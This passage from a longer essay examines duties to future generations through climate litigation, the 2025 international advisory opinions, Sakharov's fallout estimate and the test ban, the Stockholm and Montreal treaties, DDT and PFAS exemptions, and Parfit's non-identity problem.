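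The best-known defeat is *Juliana v. United States*. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government for encouraging fossil fuels, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that some of the young people had suffered real injuries, partly because of federal policy, but held that judges have no power to order and supervise a national plan for phasing out fossil fuels. The dissenting judge compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. The Supreme Court declined to revive the case in March 2025.

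*Juliana* therefore failed over the remedy, a problem the German court avoided by telling parliament to write its own plan. Constitutional text also matters, because the US Constitution doesn't mention the environment, while Montana's requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people relied on Montana's constitution to challenge a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. They won, and the state's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. In Europe, the families who challenged the European Union's climate targets in *Carvalho* lost because EU law required them to show that climate change affected them differently from everyone else. The German court expressly rejected that requirement.

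### The advisory opinions of July 2025

Two international courts published opinions on climate change within three weeks of each other. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), requested by the General Assembly, explains what international law requires of states. It describes people today as "trustees of humanity", with the task of preserving dignified living conditions and passing them on. But it gives fairness between generations a modest legal role. States must consider the interests of future generations when they carry out their existing obligations, and courts should use the principle to interpret those obligations. The principle creates no separate duty and can't override existing law.

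Later generations may get more protection from an ordinary rule that doesn't mention them. Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the court held that this duty covers the climate. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, though it doesn't have to succeed. The court called this standard of care "stringent". The means expected of a state depend on its wealth and technical capacity.

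Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion in January 2023. The court adopted it on 29 May 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2026) and published it in early July. According to Opinio Juris' *The Right to a Healthy Environment and State Obligations* (2025), the judges treated the right to a healthy environment as collective and intergenerational, protecting people who do not yet exist. They also recognised a separate right to a healthy climate, which protects present and future generations, according to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. A majority added that no state may contract out of the ban on causing massive and irreversible environmental damage. The court's view of future generations differs from the German position that unborn people have no rights yet, but a right that belongs to a whole people still needs a living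 person or body to claim it.

Neither opinion decides a dispute between parties. *Climate justice* (2025), a news report, noted that the ICJ's opinion is not legally binding, but states are still bound by the treaties and customary rules it interprets. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights says that every member of the Organization of American States should consider its interpretation. CEJIL, a legal advocacy group, argues that parliaments, governments and courts in the region must bring their laws and decisions into line with it. This argument is more plausible for countries that have ratified the American Convention on Human Rights than for the United States and Canada, which haven't.

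Courts have so far used the opinions mainly to support conclusions they could reach without them. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights cited them in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. It said officials must assess the emissions from burning the oil before approving a project, but found that Norway had not violated the campaigners' rights. In January 2026 a court in The Hague found that the Netherlands had failed to protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered the country to set binding targets. That judgment rested mainly on European human rights law.

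Also in January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention. Under the ICJ's reasoning, leaving wouldn't end the customary duty to prevent harm. A state outside the treaties would have to show that its policies meet that duty, although no court has the power to make the United States do so.

### Shue's argument against trading away safety

Courts have said less about why the safety of later people should limit what we do. The philosopher Henry Shue offers a reason in "Bequeathing Hazards" (1999). He had earlier argued that physical security is a basic right, because nobody can enjoy any other right without it. People alive in 2150 will have that right, and a danger we create now can violate it. Our profit or convenience can't justify creating the danger if we can avoid it without sacrificing anything as important.

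Shue distinguishes rights to security from rights to property. A driver who wrecks a farmer's fence can pay for a new one and leave the farmer no worse off, but he can't pay in advance for permission to cripple the farmer's child, however rich the family becomes. For the same reason, higher average incomes in 2150 may make up for lost farmland but not for people killed by heat. Economists who discount later losses usually assume instead that a large enough gain can make up for any of them.

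If this applied to every risk, however small, it would forbid almost everything, which is the difficulty Nozick raised about driving. In a later essay, "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010), Shue concentrated on threats where the possible loss is massive, we understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up, and prevention would not cost too much. He argued that we should act against such threats without waiting for an exact probability. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the cost.

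### The claims of people who are poor now

Around 730 million people have no electricity, and about 2 billion cook with wood, charcoal, dung or other polluting fuels, whose smoke kills roughly 3 million people a year. For people without electricity or clean fuel, cheap energy protects the same basic rights that Shue wants to protect for later generations, and their need is certain and immediate. The preamble to the United Nations convention likewise recognises that developing countries' energy consumption "will need to grow".

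The economist Thomas Schelling made a related argument in 1995. Most of the people who would benefit from emissions cuts a century from now will be descendants of today's poor, and they will probably be much better off than their ancestors. He argued that if rich countries want to help poor people, they should consider helping those who are poor now. Growth would also make their descendants less vulnerable to the climate. China's coal-powered growth supports part of this argument, since it helped lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty within a few decades.

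The conflict over basic needs is smaller than it looks, though. If everyone without electricity received 500 kilowatt-hours a year from gas-fired power stations, this would add about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.4% of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. That much electricity is enough for lights, a fan, a phone and a share of a refrigerator. Shue distinguished the emissions people need for subsistence from luxury emissions, and would cut the luxury emissions first. Steel, cement and fertiliser are harder cases, because poor countries will need large quantities of them and they are still expensive to make without emissions.

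If poor countries need more of the remaining carbon budget, rich countries have to manage with less. Germany was producing about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide when its environmental advisers allotted it 1.1% of the remaining budget, and a formula that counted past emissions would have given it even less. The claims of poor people are therefore a good defence of their own emissions, but not of a German motorway or an American coal plant. Schelling's argument can excuse a rich country only if the money it saves actually goes to the poor.

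### Targets and emissions

Governments have done much less for later generations than the texts promise. The IPCC estimates, in a figure the ICJ cited, that about 42% of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1850 and 2019 was emitted from 1990 onwards, mostly after governments had agreed Article 3(1). Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly two-thirds more than in 1992.

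In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every country kept its current pledges, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies. The pledges would therefore miss the Paris limit even if governments kept them, which they are not on course to do. The agreements have probably achieved something, because the programme projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. But anyone who cites climate policy as a precedent for what we may do to later generations needs to say whether they mean what governments have promised or what they have done.

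Germany has done better than most. Within months of *Neubauer*, its parliament raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045. By 2024 emissions were about 48% below their 1990 level, so they would have to fall by a third from there by 2030 to meet the target. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Neubauer, have launched a new case. They argue that the government has reversed parts of the amended Act and is again leaving an unfair share of the work to later generations.

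## Why did treaties ban persistent pollutants, and whom did the exemptions serve?

Under the climate agreements, each government still decides how much to emit, but governments have agreed to stop making or releasing several other long-lived pollutants, usually with exceptions for some users. An early case was radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, which also led scientists to estimate how many people the tests would harm over thousands of years.

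### Sakharov's estimate

In 1957 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov asked Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, to write an article against the American "clean bomb", a weapon meant to leave little fallout. Sakharov treated the request as more than a propaganda exercise, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) explained that even a clean bomb releases huge numbers of neutrons. Nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Plants take it in, animals eat the plants, and some of it ends up in every human body, where it damages cells as it decays.

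Sakharov needed a dose, a number of people and a chance of illness. From measurements of the carbon-14 that cosmic rays produce naturally, he calculated that a one-megaton explosion would give a total dose of 0.00075 roentgens, or about 0.75 mrem, spread over all the generations that lived while the carbon decayed. He assumed a steady world population of 30 billion, about ten times that of 1958. Using experiments on mice and the health of radiologists, he put the chance of a hereditary disease, cancer or other serious harm at 3 in 10,000 per roentgen. The number of victims per megaton is then

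30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.0003 = 6,750

which Sakharov, who rounded along the way, gave as 6,600. Strontium, caesium and other shorter-lived fallout raised the total to about 10,000. He thought the tests so far had released 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

Sakharov counted all 6,600 expected victims equally, though he spread them over about 8,000 years. Carbon-14 decays so slowly that only about 80 would fall ill in the first century. A discount rate of 1.4% a year would have reduced the 6,600 to the equivalent of 58 people today, and a rate of 5.5% to 15.

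The estimate has held up fairly well. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the physicist von Hippel (2022) found that Sakharov had probably assumed too large a population and too low a risk of cancer, and that the two errors roughly cancelled out. Atmospheric tests had totalled 440 megatons by 1980, when China carried out the last one. Sakharov's method gives about 3 million carbon-14 victims from these tests, and newer risk figures give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Most of these victims have not been born yet, because people will receive about 90% of the carbon-14 dose after 2050.

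Both estimates rely on the regulators' usual assumption that harm is proportional to dose, which nobody can confirm at doses this low. On Sakharov's figures, all 440 megatons would deliver about 330 mrem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in one year, but spread over thousands of years. Someone who lived through the first 70 years would receive about 3 mrem in total. A neighbour of the Yucca Mountain repository could lawfully receive five times as much every year. Because the harm looks serious only when one adds up the victims, a limit on the dose to the most exposed person would never have stopped a test on account of carbon-14.

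Defenders of nuclear testing argued that cosmic rays already give people larger doses. Sakharov answered that the tests added deaths to those caused by natural radiation, and Shrader-Frechette later made a similar argument about Yucca Mountain. The defenders also compared fallout with car accidents. Sakharov replied that cars raise living standards and cause accidents only through carelessness, for which the driver is legally responsible, whereas every nuclear explosion causes harm. He considered the tests a moral problem because nobody could prove which deaths they had caused, so nobody could be punished, and because of "the defenselessness of future generations against our acts".

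### What the estimate did for the test ban

Sakharov's article attracted no public notice in the West, but a few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar calculation. He estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects. More than 9,000 scientists signed a petition he organised against testing.

Sakharov tried to persuade Nikita Khrushchev to cancel some of the largest Soviet tests. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Talks on banning all tests then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban on all but underground tests, and von Hippel reports that this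 time the leadership listened.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July 1963. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) gave four reasons for it: reducing tension, freeing people from fallout, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. He conceded that the number of children with cancer might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards, but said that the loss of even one life, or one deformed baby "born long after all of us have gone", should concern everyone. He also objected that tests polluted other nations' air without their knowledge or consent.

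Historians disagree about how much such arguments mattered to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, Hamblin (2013) describes it as above all an arms control agreement. He takes the rush of nuclear tests in 1962 as evidence that scientific arguments about health had a "tiny impact", though governments did respond to the political trouble that fallout caused. Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that years of dispute had made fallout morally unacceptable to some leaders and advisers. Opponents of a complete ban had also developed underground testing, which let governments end most of the fallout while continuing to test.

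The treaty's wording fits both accounts. The text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists disarmament first among the governments' aims, followed by a desire to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where fallout spreads. Each side could also detect these tests without sending inspectors, and the Arms Control Association notes that Khrushchev favoured a limited ban for that reason. Fear of fallout helps explain why governments wanted an agreement, but the dispute over inspections better explains why the ban was limited. Both sides could keep improving their weapons by testing underground, and they did so for decades. Some of those tests leaked radioactivity across borders, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

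### The precautionary approach

The health effects of fallout were uncertain in 1963, as the effects of many chemicals still are. Governments agreed on a general rule for such cases in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. States are to apply this precautionary approach according to their capabilities.

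The rule removes one excuse for delay, but a government can still argue that the possible damage isn't serious, that there is too little evidence of any threat, or that the proposed measure costs too much. Critics add that a ban can also be dangerous, as the history of DDT shows.

In 2001 governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants (POPs), carbon-based chemicals that resist breakdown, build up in living things and travel far. Article 1 of the treaty text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal, sets the objective of protecting human health and the environment, "mindful of the precautionary approach". In the preamble, governments express concern about "impacts upon women and, through them, upon future generations". The phrase refers to physical transmission, since many POPs pass from mother to child through the placenta and breast milk.

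The preamble also names the indigenous peoples of the Arctic, who eat seal, whale and fish that have accumulated pollutants from factories and fields thousands of kilometres away. In the 1980s the Quebec physician Éric Dewailly tested breast milk for polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oils used in electrical equipment, and found about five times as much in Inuit mothers as in mothers in southern Quebec. The Inuit had not made these chemicals and had gained little from them.

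### How a chemical gets onto the list

The Stockholm Convention began with twelve substances, including DDT, several other insecticides, PCBs and dioxins (toxic by-products of burning). Any party can propose adding another. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts first checks the proposal against the information requirements and screening criteria in Annex D.

| Property | What the proposal must show |
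|---|---|
| Persistence | A half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment |
| Accumulation | A concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 |
| Long-range transport | Worrying levels far from the source, monitoring data or a model showing that the chemical can travel there; if it travels mainly by air, a half-life in air of more than two days |
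| Harm | Evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data indicating that harm is possible |

Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an alcohol that behaves rather like body fat, than in water. A chemical with a value of 5 dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol. The committee may also accept other evidence of persistence or accumulation. This matters for PFOS, once an ingredient of stain repellents and firefighting foam, because it binds to proteins instead of dissolving in fat.

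A half-life of six months is short compared with plutonium's 24,000 years. After five years in soil, only about a thousandth of a chemical with a six-month half-life would remain. Many listed substances last much longer than this minimum, and DDT's half-life can exceed ten years in cool soils.

If a chemical meets the criteria, the committee writes a risk profile and must decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause harm significant enough to justify worldwide action. A lack of full certainty cannot stop the proposal.

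The committee considers costs only after that. Under Annex F it gathers information on whether controls would work, what they would cost, what alternatives exist, and how a ban would affect health, farming, the economy and waste disposal. Annex F contains no discount rate and no rule that benefits must exceed costs. This order gives later generations some protection, because a manufacturer can't use the price of a substitute as evidence that a chemical is harmless, though it can still get an exemption because of that price.

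The Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of member governments, makes the final decision and must act "in a precautionary manner". It seeks consensus but can adopt a listing by a three-quarters vote. A new listing does not bind governments that opt out within a year, or countries that have never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

### Why persistence became a reason for a ban

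Suppose a factory releases one tonne a year of a chemical with a half-life of one month. The amount in the environment levels off at about 0.12 tonnes, and most of it disappears within a few months of the factory closing. If the half-life is ten years, the amount climbs for decades towards about 14 tonnes, and half of that is still there ten years after the factory closes. If regulators discover the harm late, stopping emissions therefore removes the short-lived chemical quickly but leaves much of the long-lived one in place for years.

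Regulators can set a safe dose for a chemical that breaks down quickly and adjust it as they learn more. With a persistent organic pollutant (POP), a release that looks safe today may lead to an unsafe concentration later, especially once the chemical has moved up a food chain. So the experts who apply Annex D of the Stockholm Convention don't have to establish a safe dose or show that anyone now receives a dangerous one. Toxicity data and a likely route to significant harm are enough. Some evidence of harm is still essential, because some persistent materials, such as glass, don't need to be banned.

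REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, goes further. It allows regulators to treat a substance as being of very high concern because it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, even without evidence that it is toxic.

Chemical regulators could often prevent the hazard by stopping production, but nuclear regulators had to deal with spent fuel that already existed. Under Article 3(3) of the Stockholm Convention, governments that assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of keeping new persistent organic pollutants off the market. This protects later generations better than a dose limit, as long as people can do without the chemical.

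### Exemptions with an end date

A government that can't do without a banned chemical can register for a specific exemption. The exemption normally expires five years after the ban on the chemical takes effect, and the treaty's conference may extend it for up to five more. Once nobody is registered for a particular use, no one can register for it again. Users therefore have to explain why they still need the chemical, and regulators don't have to prove the danger again each time.

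The exemptions in the annexes of the Stockholm Convention (2019) serve very different groups. Governments temporarily allowed the insecticide lindane as a second-line treatment for head lice and scabies. PFOA, a chemical once used to make non-stick coatings, received exemptions for implanted medical devices, protective clothing and semiconductor manufacturing. Plane and car makers could keep using the flame retardant decaBDE in spare parts. PFOS is still permitted, with no fixed end date, in bait for leaf-cutting ants on farms. A patient with an implant has a stronger claim than a manufacturer that wants more time to redesign a part, but the treaty uses similar procedures for both.

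Some exemptions pass the hazard on directly. Until 2030 at the latest, governments may let companies recycle plastic that contains certain banned flame retardants. Recycling saves material and reduces waste, but it puts the chemicals into new products and into the homes of people who did not buy the old ones.

PCBs have the longest timetable. The convention bans their production but lets owners keep using existing equipment, because governments did not want to scrap every transformer at once. Governments were to work towards removing this equipment from use by 2025, starting with equipment containing more than 5 litres of liquid that was over 10% PCB, and to manage the waste safely by 2028. These obligations are weakly worded, since governments must make "determined efforts" for the more contaminated equipment and only "endeavour" to find the rest.

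The 2025 date has passed and much of the material remains. A UN assessment in 2016 estimated that the world had dealt with only about 3 million of 17 million tonnes of PCB oil and contaminated equipment. The delay mainly helped power companies and other owners, who avoided replacing working machines early. Leaving a sealed transformer in place can be reasonable while a country builds a facility to destroy the oil, but old transformers leak. Poorer countries are now paying to dispose of a product made and sold mostly by companies in rich countries.

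### DDT and malaria in South Africa

Governments treated DDT differently because people were dying of malaria. Any party can join a register and use DDT to control disease-carrying insects under World Health Organization guidelines if it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative locally. Users report every three years, and the parties review at least as often whether DDT is still needed, but the permission has no end date.

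South Africa had sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses since the 1940s. In 1996 it switched to pyrethroids, insecticides that break down much faster. In 1995 the country recorded about 8,750 malaria cases. In KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, cases doubled from 14,000 in 1998 to 28,000 in 1999, according to the Mail & Guardian's *DDT used to counter malaria in KZN* (2000). The province brought DDT back early in 2000. Dave McGlew of its health department said, "This is not a situation we wanted." According to health ministry figures in SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT*, national cases reached 64,868 that year, with more than 400 deaths, and fell 88% to 7,754 in 2005.

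Supporters of DDT often cite these numbers as proof that banning it kills people. The best evidence for their view is that *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that DDT had driven out of South Africa about 50 years earlier, returned after the switch to pyrethroids. It had become resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT still killed it, so withdrawing DDT did harm.

But several other things changed at about the same time. The standard drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, was losing its effect before DDT returned, and KwaZulu-Natal replaced it with a more effective combination in 2001. South Africa, Swaziland and Mozambique also began controlling malaria together across their borders, which reduced the number of infected people and mosquitoes coming in. Heavy rain and floods early in 2000 had probably helped the mosquitoes. Comparing 2000 with 2005 can't show how much each change contributed. DDT probably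 prevented many cases, although another insecticide that still killed *funestus* might have done the same at a higher price.

Spraying DDT only on indoor walls releases far less of it into rivers and fields than spraying crops, and a health official, Dr Maharaj, told the Mail & Guardian that it therefore posed no environmental threat. But indoor spraying exposes the people who sleep in the house. Medical Xpress (2013) reported links between DDT and genital birth defects, infertility and cancer. In a study in Limpopo province, Riana Bornman and colleagues found that mothers in sprayed villages were about a third more likely to have a son with a defect of the genitals or urinary tract, though the study couldn't rule out other differences between the villages. If the link is real, the spraying that protected some families from malaria also harmed some of their sons before birth.

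Even so, the case for the exemption was strong in 2000. Malaria was already killing people, many of them poor, and the evidence against indoor spraying was much less certain. Unlike the passengers in the Routleys' bus, the households that carried most of the chemical risk also got most of the protection. They and their children would also have suffered if the government had ruled out spraying. These reasons would not justify spraying DDT on cotton. People who weigh the lives AI might save now against its later dangers face a related choice.

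The DDT exemption has lasted longer than its users hoped. In 2013 South Africa aimed to eliminate malaria by 2018, but cases rose sharply in 2017. Wits University (2022) cited the rise as a warning of how quickly progress can be undone. The country has continued to use DDT alongside a pyrethroid to keep mosquitoes from adapting to either. Better insecticides, drugs and vaccines would do more for later generations than a fixed expiry date, because they would remove the reason for the exemption.

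### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty had the advantage that good substitutes existed for the chemicals it controlled. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, can stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, and described its controls as "precautionary measures". They first agreed to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

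DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international controls in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Rich countries financed a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Members of the Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. A state that rejects a Stockholm listing risks much less. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol.

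A use counted as essential only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible. Governments requested specific quantities, and most requests were for asthma inhalers. The exemption protected patients while manufacturers developed new propellants, and by the mid-2010s it was no longer needed. DDT users have to meet a similar condition about alternatives, but they don't need approval for a fixed quantity.

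According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. Monitoring also exposed cheating in 2018, when researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

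It is less clear how much the signatories sacrificed for later people. In the 1980s the EPA estimated that controls would prevent more than 5 million skin cancer deaths in the United States by 2165. Many of those deaths would have been among people already alive, and the substitutes were fairly cheap. Some of the substitutes proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

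### New listings and the European PFAS proposal

Governments amended the Stockholm lists at every conference from 2009 to 2022, as the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) shows. In 2023 they added UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight and can cross oceans in floating debris. In May 2025 they listed the insecticide chlorpyrifos, a group of chlorinated paraffins used in metalworking and plastics, and a group of long-chain fluorinated acids. Governments had proposed all three in 2021. Each listing came with exemptions, including some that allow chlorpyrifos for particular crops and pests.

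At this pace the convention will never catch up with PFAS, a group of more than 10,000 "forever chemicals" of which PFOS and PFOA are the best known. When regulators ban one, manufacturers can switch to a close relative, and the regulators have to start again.

In January 2023 Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the European Union restrict nearly all PFAS together. Their main reason was that the chemicals or their breakdown products last so long that concentrations must rise while emissions continue, and nobody knows how to clean up a whole continent's groundwater. The five countries estimated that about 4.4 million tonnes of PFAS would reach the environment over 30 years if governments did nothing. They considered a full ban after 18 months but preferred one that allowed extra time, usually 5 or 12 years, for uses that lacked substitutes.

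Manufacturers sent in thousands of comments. Their best scientific objection is that fluoropolymers, such as the coating on a non-stick pan, shouldn't count as equivalent to PFOA just because both persist, since fluoropolymer molecules are generally too large to enter cells. Supporters of the restriction reply that making the polymers can release smaller and more mobile PFAS, and that burning or discarding the products may release more.

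The proposal has become less strict. In August 2025 the five countries published a revised version with a third option that would let some industries keep using PFAS if they controlled their emissions. Semiconductors, energy and transport were among the industries considered. The European Chemicals Agency planned to complete its scientific and economic opinions by the end of 2026, after which the European Commission would draft a law for member governments to vote on. Some narrower bans have gone ahead. In October 2025 the EU adopted a phase-out of PFAS in firefighting foam, and on 1 January 2026 France banned them in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing.

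The United States has relied more on dose limits. In 2024 the EPA capped PFOA and PFOS in drinking water at 4 parts per trillion each. In 2025 it said it would keep those two limits but give water companies until 2031 to meet them. The limits protect people who drink treated water, but removing the chemicals will keep costing money for as long as the rivers and wells contain them.

Some PFAS exemptions could help later generations as well as harm them. Many heat pumps use fluorinated refrigerants, and many batteries and hydrogen fuel cells contain fluoropolymers. If a ban slowed the replacement of fossil fuels, people in 2100 might have cleaner water but a hotter climate. An exemption for heat pumps is therefore easier to justify than one for waterproof jackets, as long as manufacturers keep looking for a refrigerant that breaks down safely.

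## Can a policy wrong people who would not otherwise exist, or who never exist?

The rules on waste, carbon and chemicals are all based on the assumption that a reckless decision today can wrong people who live much later. This is harder to defend than it looks, because large decisions also affect which people are later born, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. Extinction adds another difficulty, since it would leave no later people to have a complaint.

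### Parfit's two cases

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit compared two ways of causing the same disaster. In one, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumed that if the technician had done his job, the same people would have been born and would have escaped the leak. It makes no difference that they were unborn when he neglected the tank. Someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is likewise to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

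In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives people a slightly higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe like the technician's. In Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born after the leak die at about 40 of an incurable disease.

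The Risky Policy seems as bad as the technician's laziness. But a short argument leads to the conclusion that there is nothing wrong with it:

1. If your mother had conceived a child a month or more earlier or later than she conceived you, that child would have been somebody else.
2. An energy policy changes jobs, homes and daily routines across a country, so it changes who has children together and when. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under both policies.
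3. The victims of the catastrophe have lives that are, on the whole, well worth living.
4. The Risky Policy is therefore not worse for them than the safe policy, under which they would never have existed.
5. A choice can't be wrong if we know it will be worse for no one.

Few people dispute the claim about conception, since a different month means a different egg. The claim about the next two centuries is a safe forecast. Parfit mentioned the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asked how many of us could truly say we would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

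The same effect probably reaches the technician. If he had checked the tank, he would have got home later, and his next child might have been a different one. If that child and each descendant had two children, the eighth generation of descendants would contain 256 people who existed only because he skipped the check, as well as the descendants of anyone who married someone different because of this family. The contrast between the two cases is therefore less sharp than Parfit assumed. That makes the problem worse, because almost any decision with effects over centuries may change who suffers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* likewise stresses that the difficulty extends far beyond couples deciding when to have a child.

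The claim that the victims' lives are worth living is true of most people whom a repository would harm. Even at Yucca Mountain's higher dose limit, a neighbour who died of a cancer caused by the waste would usually have had decades of ordinary life first. (The young people who won the German climate case avoided the whole problem, because they were already alive when parliament passed the law.)

Most critics therefore dispute the last part of the argument. Some say that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no one, and others say that it can harm or wrong people without making them worse off.

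### Parfit's answer: identity makes no difference

Parfit thought the objection to the Risky Policy was just as strong as it would have been if the same people had existed either way. He tested this with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would test women during pregnancy and treat a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying. The other would test women before they conceive and tell those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy instead of handicapped. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, the children born handicapped would otherwise have been healthy, but if it cancels the tests before conception, they would otherwise not have existed, because their parents would have had other children. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and many readers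 will agree.

He concluded that if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if they are worse off than people might have been, whether or not they are the same people. This also explains why, if two fourteen-year-old girls each have a baby and give it a poor start in life, only one may seem open to criticism, even though the babies are in the same position. The first girl could have waited and given a later child a better start. The second was about to become sterile, so her only alternative was to have no child. A community that chooses the Risky Policy is like the first girl, because it could have had different and safer descendants.

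Parfit admitted he had no adequate reply to people who rejected this principle. He said he would be tempted to suppress the argument about identity, in case they concluded that the distant effects of policy mattered less. Another weakness of his answer is that it explains what is bad about the catastrophe without giving its victims any complaint of their own.

### Harm without being worse off

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argued that a careless policy on radioactive waste harms its victims even if they would not otherwise have existed. On her account, an action harms someone if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. Harman compares the victim's condition with a healthy human life, not with what would otherwise have happened to that person. A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix also harms the patient, but he may operate because leaving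 it in would harm her more.

A defender of the policy could reply that it also gives its victims everything good in their lives. Harman grants this, but points out that the safe policy would have given equally good lives to other people. These benefits cancel out, which leaves serious illness to weigh against some inconvenience for us. She also denies that a large enough benefit always excuses a harm. The Nazis wronged a man they imprisoned in a camp, she argues, even if the experience deepened his understanding of life so much that he was better off overall and did not wish it undone.

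This works well for nuclear waste and DDT, where the harms are cancers and birth defects. It covers less of the damage from climate change, because people who are healthy but much poorer than the people who would have existed instead are not clearly in a harmed state. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* accepts that polluters harm later people in a way that matters morally, but argues that this gives us weaker reasons to stop polluting than we intuitively believe. An example gives this argument some support. Suppose two people die of the same cancer at 40, and one would otherwise have lived to 90 while the other would never have existed. Only the first has lost fifty years of life.

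### Rights that the victims' existence does not cancel

In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward argued that a policy can wrong people who owe their existence to it, because it can violate their rights. As Harman describes his view, later people have a right that others not knowingly adopt policies that will kill, injure or poison them, at least when a safer policy is available and no weighty reason justifies the danger. Shue's claim that a hazard we create now can violate the security of people in 2150 needs an argument of this kind, because our emissions policies will affect which people exist then.

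Parfit had already objected that someone glad to be alive would waive such a right. Some victims might, but nobody can waive it for them before they are born. A woman dying at 40 can also be glad to have lived and still refuse to excuse the people who poisoned her.

Harman's objection is harder to answer. Woodward accepts that patients have no right against an amputation that saves their lives. Harman asks why later people should then have a right against being poisoned by a policy without which they would never have lived. Woodward could reply that the surgeon had no safer way to help the patient. But the community had no safer way to help these particular victims either, since the safe policy would have benefited different people.

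### Kumar's answer: how we took them into account

Rahul Kumar's "Risking Future Generations" (2018) focuses on how the decision-makers treated the victims rather than on how the victims' lives went. He starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We can work out what a person could reasonably reject from her "standpoint" alone, without knowing her name or genes. Her standpoint consists of the reasons that anyone in her position would have, such as not wanting to die at 40. A driver who races past a parent and child wrongs them both, even though he knows nothing about them as individuals and doesn't hit them.

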